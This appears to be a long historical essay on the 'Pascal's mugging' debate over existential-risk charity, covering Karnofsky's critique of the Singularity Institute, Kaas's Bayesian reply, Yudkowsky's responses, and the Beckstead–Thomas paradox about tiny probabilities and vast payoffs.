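Karnofsky relied on his two essays in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his May 2012 review of the institute on LessWrong. Supporters often told him that the institute's goal was so important that it would be a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success". He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the institute's most prominent members also rejected it. He knew of the objections to his essays but still thought his reasoning was valid, and he believed that the issue explained many of the differences between supporters of GiveWell's top charities and supporters of the institute.

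The section on this argument takes up only three short paragraphs of a very long review. Karnofsky had two main reasons for not recommending the institute. He thought its approach to Friendly AI would raise the risk of catastrophe if it had any effect at all, and he saw little evidence that its staff were suited to the work. Neither reason depends on the adjustment formula. He called the reduction of existential risk a promising area for philanthropy, and advised donors committed to it to put their money in a fund for future grants. He therefore directed his charge of mugging at one argument for donating, not at the whole field.

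Luke Muehlhauser (2012) replied for the institute in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, which gave the subject three sentences. He wrote that a forthcoming post by the writer Steven Kaas would explain some problems with Karnofsky's essays, and that some of the institute's leading figures did not use arguments from small probabilities anyway. He added, "We in fact argue that the probability of a large impact is not tiny." This answers the supporters whom Karnofsky quoted but is not a complete answer to Karnofsky, whose formula penalises any estimate with a large error, even if the probability in it is not tiny.

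### Kaas's critique

The promised post, Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, appeared in 2013. The institute, by then called MIRI, paid for it, and Karnofsky gave feedback. The post begins with an example that explains Karnofsky's point without bell curves.

Suppose a donor is considering a charity that is trying to invent "metawidgets". There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets are impossible and a donation achieves 0, a 50% chance that they are modestly useful and it achieves 1, and a 0.01% chance that they are wonderful and it achieves 100. The modest possibility contributes 0.5 to the expected value, 50 times the 0.01 contributed by the wonderful one.

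The donor now commissions the best available analysis, which gives the correct answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. Suppose it gives 100. The chance of this result is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 if metawidgets are wonderful and 1/6 if they are not. The result is therefore four times as likely if it is true, so the ratio changes from 50:1 to 50:4. The expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54.

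A more reliable analysis would change the example's conclusion. If the analysis were correct 99% of the time, an answer of 100 would be 298 times as likely if true than if false, and the ratio would become 50:298. The donor should then expect a return of about 3.4, nearly all of it from the wonderful possibility. A high estimate from a poor method deserves little weight, but how little depends on the quality of the method and how improbable the high value was beforehand.

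Karnofsky's model made the claimed high value extraordinarily improbable before any estimate was considered. Kaas calculated that under the normal prior, a true value ten standard deviations above average is only e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², times as likely as an average one. Overcoming this would take as much evidence as the results of 72 coin flips. A rough estimate with an error equal to its own size supplies almost none, since it favours the claimed value over zero by only about 1.65 to 1, however large the claim. Anyone who accepts both numbers has to ignore the estimate, but accepting the prior already means accepting nearly all of that conclusion.

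Kaas also warned against counting the prior twice, as a commenter, Oscar Cunningham, had earlier. Suppose a careful researcher finds raw evidence for a value of 10 with an error of 1. She shares Karnofsky's prior, so she reports 5. A donor who mistakes the 5 for raw evidence and adjusts it again gets 2.5. The same thing happens informally when someone lowers their guesses because the result looks too good to be true. Kaas did not think this was the main problem, and conceded that a rough intuitive adjustment might be better than none.

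### How much the choice of prior decides

Karnofsky had said that a log-normal prior would lead to the same broad conclusions. Kaas, crediting another commenter, Guy Srinivasan, replied that the switch changes the calculation. If the natural logarithm of a charity's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the median charity has a value of 1, but a few excellent charities raise the average to e^(σ²/2), which is 1.65 when σ is 1, about 90 when σ is 3 and about 270,000 when σ is 5. Someone who adjusts the logarithm and then converts it back without this correction will underestimate the expected value, by much more if the prior is wide.

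Salamon's estimate illustrates how much this matters. Her eight lives per dollar is about 33,000 times GiveWell's 2026 figure for bed nets in the Congo. Suppose the typical charity does a hundredth as much good per dollar as the nets, and charities vary around it by a factor of either 10 or 100 per standard deviation. The table gives a donation's adjusted expected value relative to bed nets.

| Typical error in Salamon's estimate | Charities vary by a factor of 10 | Charities vary by a factor of 100 |
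|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | about 70 times the nets | about 14,000 times |
| A factor of 100 | about 1.7 times | about 3,600 times |
| A factor of 1,000 | about half | about 1,600 times |

With the narrower prior, nets become the better choice at an error somewhere between 100 and 1,000. An error of that size is plausible, because Salamon's four probabilities and her cost estimate were all guesses. With the wider prior, the institute is the better choice in every row.

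However, the wider prior implies that a charity the donor knows nothing about has an expected value about 400 times that of bed nets, because of the small chance that it is one of the superb ones. A donor who believed this would do better to give to a charity picked at random than to buy nets, which is a strange conclusion. This supports Karnofsky's suspicion of very wide priors, but it does not justify his bell curve, because many priors lie between the two.

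Kaas explored that middle ground with a Pareto distribution, a common model for quantities such as wealth, where a few values are enormous. In his model, every charity saves at least ten lives per million dollars, and the probability of saving at least x lives is (x/10)^(−1.5). One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, the figure he took as the claim for international aid. One in a million saves at least 100,000, the figure he took as the claim for reducing existential risk.

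This prior passes Karnofsky's test, since the probability falls a thousandfold while the payoff rises only a hundredfold. But the product of payoff and probability falls only from 1 to 0.1, so the riskier charity needs evidence only about ten times as strong as that for aid. Salamon's higher figure of eight million lives per million dollars would start with a probability of about one in 700 million and need evidence about 90 times as strong. That is a demanding standard for an estimate based on guesses, but it is far lower than 10²².

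Kaas argued that odds of one in a million are easier to overcome than they sound. Most of those million charities are obviously not trying to save as many lives as possible, so a donor can rule them out at once. People also routinely become sure of things that started with worse odds. The odds against a particular person in a foreign city being an old acquaintance may be billions to one, but anyone who meets the acquaintance there soon becomes sure. The comparison helps less than Kaas wanted, because a familiar face is very strong evidence, and nobody had comparable evidence for a plan to make future AI safe.

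He also tried a simpler calculation, which assumed that a donation would either save lives at the rate Salamon estimated or achieve nothing. She had put the cost of saving a life at about ten cents, and he used $1,000 for international aid. On those figures, aid is the better choice only if the chance that she is right is below one in 10,000. Kaas thought it would take extreme confidence to assign a lower probability than that. With GiveWell's 2026 figure for the Congo, the threshold would be about one in 33,000.

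This resembles the flat discount that Karnofsky rejected, but is more reasonable here because Salamon, unlike a mugger, could not keep raising her claim. The bet's weakness is its assumption that the worst possible result is zero, since an equal chance of equal harm would cancel the benefit. Kaas accepted that donors have to check for such harm, and cited Karnofsky's argument that the institute's approach was dangerous.

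### Fat tails and the original puzzle

Karnofsky had also presented his formula as an answer to Pascal's mugging in Yudkowsky's sense, using 3^^^3 people as his example. The formula handles that number only because it assumes a bell-curve prior, under which the probability of a payoff falls much faster than the payoff grows. Yudkowsky's puzzle starts from the prior used in Solomonoff induction, under which adding a few arrows to the number makes the payoff unimaginably larger but the claim only slightly less probable.

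Such a prior has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values keep a substantial share of the probability. It fails Karnofsky's test because the probability of a payoff of at least X falls more slowly than X rises. An ordinary Bayesian adjustment doesn't help, because multiplying a fat-tailed prior by weak evidence gives another fat tail. Karnofsky took the strange results as a reason to reject such priors. Kaas replied that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that leading to sensible decisions isn't a valid reason to choose one.

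Kaas tested people's real priors with an imaginary coin that always lands heads if humanity has an astronomically large future that people can save or lose, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Forty heads favor the large future by about a trillion to one, so anyone they would persuade cannot have started with a probability far below one in a trillion. Someone who assigned it a probability of one in 3^^^3 would not change their mind even after more heads than there are atoms in the observable universe.

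The coin example is a good argument against denying that the future could be huge, but it is much less relevant to whether a small nonprofit can affect that future. The formula's failure on the original puzzle also does little to weaken Karnofsky's practical advice, because Salamon's figure was far smaller than 3^^^3, and a donor can decide how far to trust that figure without knowing how to respond to a stranger who claims to have magic powers.

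### Karnofsky's answer in 2013

Karnofsky replied in the comments under Kaas's essay that he agreed with its title, that Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity. He wrote that it does defeat a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong case that it can make an impact. He thought a possible vast benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one, and he wanted readers to remember this agreement more than the remaining disputes.

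Karnofsky denied that his prior made any particular event extremely improbable. The prior applied to how much better one action is than the alternatives, not to the number of lives at stake. Suppose one action has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, and another has a 50% chance of saving one. In expected lives saved, the first is better by a factor of 2 × 10²⁰. A sceptic can doubt this without denying that 10³⁰ people might live, because the probability assigned to the first action may be too high, or the calculation may leave out most of what the second achieves.

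Karnofsky thought people who made such comparisons tended to neglect what he called "flow-through effects". A child who survives malaria may go on to help other people, who help others in turn, with a small chance of enormous consequences. Beckstead had made a similar point in the same discussion, proposing that donors define a life saved to include all its later effects.

Counting the nets' effect on extinction risk greatly reduces the safety group's advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that $1,000 given to an AI safety group lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁹, and that $1,000 spent on nets lowers it by 10⁻¹⁴ by making societies slightly healthier and more stable. With 10³⁰ future lives at stake, the first donation saves 10²¹ lives in expectation and the second saves 10¹⁶. The first is still 100,000 times better, but a donor who counted only the children the nets protect directly would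 have put the difference at more than 10²¹. The number of future lives also cancels out of the comparison, as it did when Bostrom compared safety with speed, so a supporter of the safety group can no longer win the argument by assuming a larger future.

Kaas had considered a version of this idea in his essay and found the effect small. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings the settlement of space forward by a month, or about 25 milliseconds per person. A year's delay in settlement is about as bad as a one in several billion chance of extinction, so saving one life, through its effect on economic growth, is worth a reduction in extinction risk of less than one in 10¹⁸. A million dollars spent on existential risk would match a million dollars of aid if it lowered the risk by only about one in 10¹⁵.

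That calculation covers only speed. Growth might also make humanity safer or less safe, and Kaas had no estimate for either effect. He thought it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries turned out to be the best way to prevent extinction. But he agreed with Beckstead that once donors count such effects, the gap between efficient charities is no longer astronomical.

Karnofsky ended his answer by addressing the complaint that very low priors are dogmatic. If someone promises to pick a whole number at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, a listener must assign each number a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But when the person announces the result, the listener believes it at once. A very low prior is therefore compatible with an open mind, provided that strong evidence can arrive. Kaas made the same point with his story about the acquaintance abroad, so the two men agreed on more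 of the theory than their essays suggest. Karnofsky expected that they still disagreed about how strong a case a charity has to make and whether MIRI had made one.

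## Yudkowsky's reply that the case did not rest on small probabilities, 2009 to 2014

In his answer to Kaas, Karnofsky also wrote that many LessWrong readers thought an argument resembling Pascal's mugging was enough to show that a charity was outstanding. Yudkowsky began his reply by asking "Who?" He wrote that he was against Pascal's mugging and had invented the term for something he considered a fallacy. By then he had been objecting to how people used Pascal's name for four years, and had been telling his colleagues not to argue from small probabilities for at least two years.

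### Large stakes in 2009

Yudkowsky published *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* in March 2009 in response to a conversation over lunch. He had said that known physics does not allow anyone to live forever, but that it might be wrong. He had argued that if an infinite future is possible, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake. Someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He had often heard the same question about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later technology can revive them.

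Yudkowsky answered that Pascal's wager fails because the Christian God is a very complex hypothesis, and so has a tiny probability, and because equally improbable gods would punish the same bet. He did not consider the size of the reward a flaw. He thought people heard about a large payoff, were reminded of the wager, and assumed without checking that the probability was tiny too. But a large payoff doesn't imply a tiny probability. For example, people don't compare having a suspicious lump examined to Pascal's wager, even though the stakes are very large.

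A LessWrong reader later estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. He gave at least 95% to preserving the brain preserving the mind, 80% to freezing keeping the necessary information, 30% to future people developing the technology, and 20% to his body staying frozen until someone chose to revive him, which multiply to about 5%. He thought this was worth $20 a month, but at ten times the price he would have waited until he was richer. Another reader pointed out that he had left out the chance of dying in a way that allows good preservation, which was below one half for people of that reader's age. Including it lowers the estimate to about 2%, which is still large enough to weigh against the price.

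Yudkowsky published the post more than a year before Karnofsky compared existential risk charities to Pascal's mugging, so he did not invent the distinction to answer Karnofsky. But the post doesn't discuss AI or charity, and its example from physics is poor, because with an infinite payoff, as in Pascal's own argument, the size of the probability makes no difference. Yudkowsky believed that the chance of an infinite future was substantial, but what he said at lunch did not depend on that, so the person who mentioned Pascal had a point.

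### What he told his colleagues

In August 2011 Yudkowsky commented on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's essay on expected value. He wrote that he had told others at the institute "over and over" to stop using "small probability of large impact" arguments, and had told supporters of cryonics the same. He thought that anyone who could not argue for a medium probability of a large impact should not bother. Another commenter replied to confirm this.

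Yudkowsky objected to these arguments partly because they cut off discussion. If a critic says the risk from AI is small and a supporter answers that even a small risk is worth addressing, they stop discussing how large the risk is. He thought a listener could reasonably take this as a bad sign, because people who try to end a debate probably expect to do worse if it continues. He also thought listeners sensed that people argue this way mostly when their case is weak.

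These comments are good evidence of Yudkowsky's own view, but they also show that some of his colleagues had used the argument, since he had to keep telling them to stop. Six months earlier, the institute's staff had told Karnofsky that they did not argue this way. That fits Yudkowsky and the official appeals, but not the institute as a whole.

Yudkowsky himself argued that smarter-than-human AI would very probably have an extremely large impact, and that people could do something about it. He wrote that any plan for the world's philanthropy that did not include $10 million a year for Friendly AI was "just stupid", because future generations would obviously think so. The $10 million was about twenty times what the institute was spending.

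In an online exchange with the science fiction writer Greg Egan, Yudkowsky said that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were "easily larger than 10%". If someone could make a good argument that they were below 1%, he said, his side would drop AI until people had dealt with more realistic dangers. He gave molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, as an example of a neglected risk that would then matter more.

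A Pascal's mugger could not make this offer, because his demand is supposed to work however small the probability is. But the offer was hard to take up because nobody knew how to establish such a figure. One reader wanted to bet against Yudkowsky at odds of 1,000 to 1, but nobody could collect on the bet if humanity were wiped out.

### Fermi's ten per cent

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that people often make dangers seem less likely than they are, and he illustrated this with a story about three physicists. He did not conclude that people should ignore every danger that seems unlikely.

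Leo Szilard had realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make atomic weapons possible, and his friend Isidor Rabi took the idea to Enrico Fermi, who said "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went back to ask why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

Yudkowsky thought the mistake here was Fermi's estimate of ten per cent, although the exchange looks like a success for multiplying a low probability by a large impact. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but known physics gave no particular reason to doubt that one could happen, and a discovery that it was impossible would have been a surprise. He suspected that Fermi was playing the sober sceptic and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. Yudkowsky concluded that a person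 who refuses to act on tiny probabilities must also reject the clever arguments that make probabilities tiny. Someone who does only the first is "half a rationalist" and more likely to ignore a real danger.

One of these clever arguments is to list many things that must all go right and leave out the alternative ways to succeed. Ten steps that are each 80% likely have a joint probability of only 11%, so almost any plan looks hopeless if a critic divides it into enough steps. Counting the alternatives raises the total. If three independent efforts each have a 7% chance of preventing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20%. Another clever argument is to group Szilard with all the people who have believed the fate of the world depended on them, most of whom were wrong.

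The warning is sound, but the story is convenient because readers know that Szilard was right. Physicists could also test his idea within a few years, whereas nobody in 2013 could test whether the institute's research would make a future AI safe. Yudkowsky's explanation of Fermi's figure is also easy to misuse, because no sceptic can argue that a probability really is low if every low estimate is taken as a sign of wanting an excuse.

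In the post, Yudkowsky rejected plans that relied on a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff, which he considered almost certainly doomed in practice. When a reader asked where he drew the line, he said that he was usually willing to ignore a one-time probability of 0.1%. He considered 10% much too high to leave out of a major decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. Another reader objected to using a number as the test, and thought that a probability becomes "Pascalian" only when it is too small for anyone to estimate meaningfully. For example, if humanity's future depended on a particular person not winning the lottery, the danger would be minute, but anyone could calculate it. This is close to Karnofsky's definition, which depended on whether anyone had grounds for the estimate.

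### The review of Salamon's slides

After Yudkowsky asked who believed in Pascal's mugging, one commenter linked to the 2011 discussion of eight lives per dollar, and another mentioned a probability of 1 in 2,000. Before looking at Salamon's talk, Yudkowsky promised to renounce its argument on MIRI's behalf if it gave Friendly AI no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He wrote that he did not take on long projects at such odds, though he sometimes avoided doing things because of dangers that small.

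Under this rule, Yudkowsky was prepared to disown a calculation that a strict maximiser of expected value would have accepted, even counting only people already alive. One chance in 2,000 of saving 7 billion people equals 3.5 million lives saved in expectation. Salamon's figures imply that this chance would cost about $61 million, or about $17 per life, which is less than 1/200 of the cost of saving a life with bed nets in the Congo.

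Yudkowsky then watched the video and found that the 1 in 2,000 was not on the slides. The commenter conceded that it came from a LessWrong discussion. Turning to Salamon's four probabilities, Yudkowsky thought 80% was rather low for the chance that anyone ever builds such an AI. He also thought 80% was low for the chance of not surviving one without safeguards, since a 20% chance of survival would be an "amazing bonanza". He suspected she had unconsciously chosen moderate figures because they sounded reasonable. He did not comment on the 40% for safeguards, and he called the 30% for current work arguably too low. Raising both 80% figures to 95% would increase the product only from about 8% to 11%.

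He did not necessarily agree with her result, but he wrote that a 7% chance of a large payoff was not a Pascal's wager and was a good enough reason for sane people to act. He compared it to the chance people take in starting an internet company. The comparison fits awkwardly with his discomfort about building a life around a 10% chance, because a founder whose company fails can start another a few years later, while he had spent his whole career on Friendly AI.

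Yudkowsky also distinguished an effort's total probability of success from the probability added by each dollar. He accepted that each dollar given to a large effort adds very little, but said the argument would be Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone then used the large payoff to end the discussion.

Suppose the world spent his $10 million a year on Friendly AI for 20 years. If the $200 million raised humanity's chance of survival by five percentage points, each dollar would add one chance in four billion. If it raised the chance by only one in a million, each dollar would add one in 200 trillion. Both figures per dollar look absurdly small, and donors have no intuition for the difference between them. The totals are easy to tell apart, because most people would fund a 5% chance of saving humanity and many would balk at one in a million.

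Yudkowsky was less persuasive about people who thought Friendly AI had a good chance of mattering but MIRI had only a tiny chance of creating it. He called this a "wrongheaded attempt at modesty" and argued that if nobody is working on an important problem, people should put more effort into it. That is a good reason for someone to do the work, but a donor still has to decide whether MIRI can do it. The charge of modesty also didn't fit Karnofsky, who thought that AI was a serious risk and that MIRI was poorly suited to reducing it.

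### What the 30% has to mean

The commenter who had mentioned 1 in 2,000 then attacked Salamon's last step. Yudkowsky had defended the 30% by saying that if some other group eventually succeeded, its work would probably owe something to MIRI. The commenter answered that this was not enough, because for a donation to be worth what Salamon claimed, humanity would have to live if MIRI had the money and die if it did not.

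The commenter was right. If an engineer reports a crack in a bridge that an inspector would have found the next day, the report is part of why people repaired the bridge. But it saved nobody unless the bridge would have collapsed before the inspection. Yudkowsky's defence shows that MIRI might contribute to a good outcome, but not that the outcome would be bad without it. Salamon's 30% was also for current work in general, so the figure for one organisation should be lower.

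Even after the correction, her estimate does not amount to a Pascal's wager. Her other three probabilities multiply to 25.6%, and the table shows the overall probability for different values of the fourth.

| Chance that the work makes the difference | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 30% (Salamon's figure) | 7.7% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 1% | about 1 in 400 |
| 0.2% | about 1 in 2,000 |

A critic who accepts the other steps has to put the probability of the last one at about 1 in 500 to bring the overall probability down to the level that Yudkowsky had promised to disown. Someone who thought MIRI incompetent might well do that. The commenter argued that such low figures were natural for a group that had not done anything else impressive. Karnofsky doubted MIRI for the same reason.

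The commenter's other objection was that the donor's probability matters, not the fundraiser's. Suppose a swindler claims that there is a 50% chance that 10³⁰ people will die unless someone gives him money. His listeners don't believe the 50%, but they pay anyway because the number of people is so large. They have fallen for a Pascal's mugging even though nobody asked them to act on a small probability.

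Yudkowsky's reply is seriously limited because it doesn't cover every donor's reasoning. He sincerely believed the probability was substantial, so he was not reasoning like the victim of a Pascal's mugging. But a donor who put the chance at one in a billion and gave because the future could be so large was reasoning that way. The LessWrong commenter who calculated 10¹⁸ lives for a dollar a year had offered donors exactly that reason. It is unknown how many donors gave because of it, and Yudkowsky had at least told people not to use the argument.

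### Future galaxies and the better alternative

Yudkowsky did think the stakes were astronomical. He called Salamon's figure of 7 billion lives a "stupidly low number", because he thought future galaxies were worth far more than everyone now alive. He was somewhat reassured that her slide added all future generations, which made the figure a minimum. He preferred not to count lives at all, and thought any work on existential risk should be judged by how much it raised the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning a happy civilisation spread across the galaxies.

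He would turn down a tiny chance of such an outcome mainly because he thought a better chance should always be available. Humanity faced several technologies that could decide its future, including nanotechnology, advanced biotechnology and AI. If one project had only a tiny chance of affecting the result, another would have a larger chance, and a donor should support that one. A 7% chance is 140 times better than a 1 in 2,000 chance, regardless of how much the future is worth.

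That answer depends on there being projects with medium-sized chances of success that can use the money. Yudkowsky conceded that donations are not always easy to redirect, since people who give to asteroid research may not be willing to give to AI instead. The answer also compares existential risk projects only with each other. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* he wrote that nobody could justifiably give up even a tiny reduction in existential risk for work that did not contribute to an intergalactic civilisation. By that standard, even if every existential risk project had only a tiny chance of success, the best of them would still come before bed nets.

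Yudkowsky rejected the argument from tiny probabilities as a guide for action but kept the values it depends on. This was consistent as long as he was right that better odds were available. A critic who thought nobody had more than a one in a million chance of making AI safe could accept everything Yudkowsky said about small probabilities and still object that his view of the future led to Pascal's mugging.

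Yudkowsky had another reason, which did not depend on the alternatives. He thought it was "bad rationalist form" to argue that a probability can be arbitrarily tiny, because whoever argues this way stops paying attention to the facts. He would therefore refuse to use the argument even where his values seemed to support it.

### The leverage penalty

Yudkowsky returned to the original puzzle in May 2013 in *Pascal's Muggle*. He complained that people had come to use "Pascal's mugging" for the feeling of being mugged by a high-stakes charity, whether or not the probability was low. He wrote that this was enough to make him "regret having ever invented the term". MIRI's defenders were still quoting the passage in 2022.

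The post develops Hanson's 2007 suggestion into a leverage penalty, under which the prior probability of being able to affect N people shrinks roughly as 1/N. The penalty seems to go too far. In the post's main story, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and the listener gives the claim a one in a googolplex chance of being true. The listener still refuses after the stranger tears open the sky, because overcoming such a prior would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than a human brain could receive in a lifetime.

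Yudkowsky called this listener a Muggle, after the people in the Harry Potter books who cannot do magic. The listener, a physicist, makes the same mistake at work. A colleague shows him simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy, and he rejects them because they imply that future people could use dark energy to create a googolplex of lives. If that were true, people on Earth today could affect all those lives by surviving or not surviving, and the penalty makes this too improbable for him to believe.

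Someone who claims to be protecting the whole future of humanity seems to face the same objection. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of the few who can affect so much life is about 10⁻⁶⁸, after a small allowance for other people who might also influence the result. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, the information in 226 coin flips, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Anyone who looks around a room and sees present-day Earth therefore has more than enough evidence of being in that unusual position.

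Yudkowsky then considered someone who is also one of perhaps 10,000 people to make a major contribution to a project that saves the future. Only one person in ten million does that, which adds about another 23 bits of improbability. Most of the improbability therefore comes from living on Earth at this time, and everyone alive has already overcome that part.

The first step is convincing, and it refutes the idea that nobody could be in a position to affect the distant future. The last 23 bits of evidence are harder to get than the arithmetic suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that clicking a donation button can identify someone as one of the 10,000. The click shows that the person has given to a charity that works on existential risk, but not that the charity will succeed. He objected that people who group themselves with all the cranks who expected to save the world can never reach a different conclusion,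 because they will dismiss any further evidence as more self-deception. But they still need some evidence that a crank would not have, and Karnofsky had asked the institute for such evidence.

For enormous numbers, Yudkowsky found a way to make the listener more responsive to evidence. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if he is lying. The probability of his claim rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N. Multiplied by N lives, that gives an expected billion lives for five dollars, so the listener should pay. Naming a much larger N would leave the reason to pay unchanged, and only better evidence could make the offer more attractive.

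Under this rule alone, the stranger's offer is still a bargain even without any evidence, at about one expected life for five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore also kept the penalty for complexity. If the stranger's story takes 100 bits to specify, his offer is worth less than 10⁻³⁰ of a life until he produces some evidence.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about a person who hands over the money while remaining almost certain that it will do no good. If he saw the sky torn open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and ask the mugger to explain. He would do this only if it actually happened, and would give nothing to a mugger who merely asked him to imagine it.

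Yudkowsky called the proposal "recent and weak even by my standards" and said the problem was wide open. Hanson approved of the general approach but expected people to find new scenarios that would upset it. Yudkowsky also thought applying the lessons to real charities was probably a bad idea. His defence of MIRI did not need a solution to the puzzle, because he believed the reachable universe is too small to cause the problem and people alive now should expect many "medium-sized opportunities" to affect that universe.

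### The conversation of January 2014

Karnofsky answered the question "Who?" in person when he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 16 January 2014. They published a transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky where he had got "the Pascal's mugging thing". Karnofsky said it came from conversations in which he explained his doubts about MIRI and people answered, "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and that the conversation always ended there. He told the two men that he was not accusing them.

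Karnofsky named three people who had argued this way between about 2007 and 2009, though their names are redacted in the transcript. Muehlhauser agreed that they "certainly aren't random people". Yudkowsky, who a year earlier had called people who argued this way "mysterious hosts of silly people", said that he had argued with one of the three and asked that person to stop telling people about low-probability arguments. This is better evidence than his 2011 remark, because Karnofsky had heard the arguments firsthand and he and Yudkowsky agreed that at least one person had made them.

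They also agreed about a related mistake. Karnofsky said that people in the community constantly went from having no idea whether something would happen to giving it at least a one in a thousand chance. He found this absurd but could not fully explain why. Yudkowsky had recently argued at length about the same thing at Oxford, where people had reasoned that because their model of the Large Hadron Collider might be wrong, they had to assume some minimum chance that the collider would destroy the world. Karnofsky asked him to write a post about the mistake.

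Karnofsky also complained that people kept citing Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* as proof that existential risk was the most important cause, although the paper does not address whether anyone else is already working on the problem. Yudkowsky agreed and suggested a joint statement. After rereading the paper, he said that everything in it seemed correct but that he could see why they would all now want a caveat: the paper did not show that charities devoted to existential risk were the best way to reduce it.

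Yudkowsky's giving advice suggests that he meant this. He said that after MIRI's latest fundraiser went well, he announced that the next dollar would do more good at the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. He thought that money for AI research would do much less good beyond about $10 million a year, and that once existential risk had enough funding, the next donation should go to something like malaria nets. Someone whose argument depended only on the size of the future would have no reason to stop at $10 million.

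The two men still disagreed about the stakes. Karnofsky was willing to assume for the sake of argument that the future might contain a vast number of lives, but he would not let such a speculative number determine his actions. He compared the value of humanity to that of a beautiful painting. He would very much like to clean the dirt off it, as he would like to end present suffering, but he was not sure that a painting a billion times larger would be a billion times better. Yudkowsky answered that if Karnofsky could visit an intergalactic civilisation, he would obviously see how much it was worth, and Karnofsky replied that in ten years he would probably know what was wrong with that argument.

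Karnofsky preferred to give each view of the world influence in proportion to its plausibility, whatever numbers it produced. Yudkowsky saw that this protects people from Pascal's mugging but worried that it also leads them to neglect real risks. He imagined a ticket that pays its buyer a dollar and has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else a million dollars. If a million people each bought one, they would gain $1 million and cost others about $10 million. An altruist who gives little weight to improbable harms would buy the ticket every time. Yudkowsky thought people had to take small probabilities into account when they were well measured and the gamble was repeated.

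He added that this did not bother him much, because he considered AI "a mainline, greater than 50 percent chunk of probability." Nearly all the figures he gave in these years described how likely AI was to be dangerous or decisive. He never put a number of his own on the chance that MIRI's work would prevent a catastrophe, although the total probability depends on it. He therefore supported his claim that the odds were not tiny with a good deal of argument about the danger, but much less about whether MIRI's work could prevent it.

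Late in the conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of how AI would develop might explain the whole disagreement. Karnofsky thought that was possible. He believed that human-level AI, if it came, was overwhelmingly likely to be good. He also called existential risks "a great opportunity" for donors because work on them had far too little funding, and he expected to put some money into it.

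### The inventor of the term

Yudkowsky, the man most often associated with the charge, reminded Karnofsky during the conversation that he had invented the phrase "Pascal's mugging", "and not as something that you ought to do!" His coining of the phrase shows that by 2007 he knew about this kind of reasoning and did not think people should act on it. Together with his comments of 2009 and 2011, this makes it very unlikely that he was knowingly asking for money because of a tiny chance.

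Yudkowsky's understanding of the puzzle doesn't show that his estimates were right. If MIRI's real chance of success was one in a million, he was wrong about the probability, and his understanding would not have reduced the loss to a donor who trusted him. It also doesn't answer the charge against the people who told Karnofsky "if there's even a chance", some of whom had presumably read the 2007 post.

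Coining the term also gives Yudkowsky less authority over the argument than he sometimes claimed. In 2013 he said that he had invented it for a fallacy, but a fallacy contains an identifiable mistake. He had asked his readers to help him find one in 2007, and he was still looking in May 2013. He could fairly complain that Karnofsky used the phrase for something other than the original puzzle. But Karnofsky had said what he meant by it, and Karnofsky's objection that nobody had good grounds for the probabilities did not depend on the name.

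## Philosophers on small chances of vast benefits, 2013 to 2026

While Yudkowsky was still looking for the mistake in Pascal's mugging, academic philosophers took up the same question. Nick Beckstead, who had compared existential risk to voting in the discussion at GiveWell, wrote a chapter about it in his 2013 doctoral thesis and later reworked it with Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford. They found that anyone who refuses tiny chances of vast benefits on principle must either turn down a trade that looks obviously good or give up a basic rule of consistency.

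### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God has given a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That seems well worth the risk. He then keeps offering further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

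| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 2,301 | 10²³⁰¹ | about 10% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die that night. The series as a whole looks disastrous, even though each trade looked like an improvement.

A theory can handle the chain of trades in three ways. On a "reckless" theory, the whole chain is acceptable because any chance of a benefit, however tiny, is better than a certain good if the benefit is large enough. Most philosophers now call this fanaticism. On a "timid" theory, one of the trades is not worth making, so at some point no finite increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. On a "non-transitive" theory, each trade is worth making, but the last ticket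 is not better than the first. This breaks the rule that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

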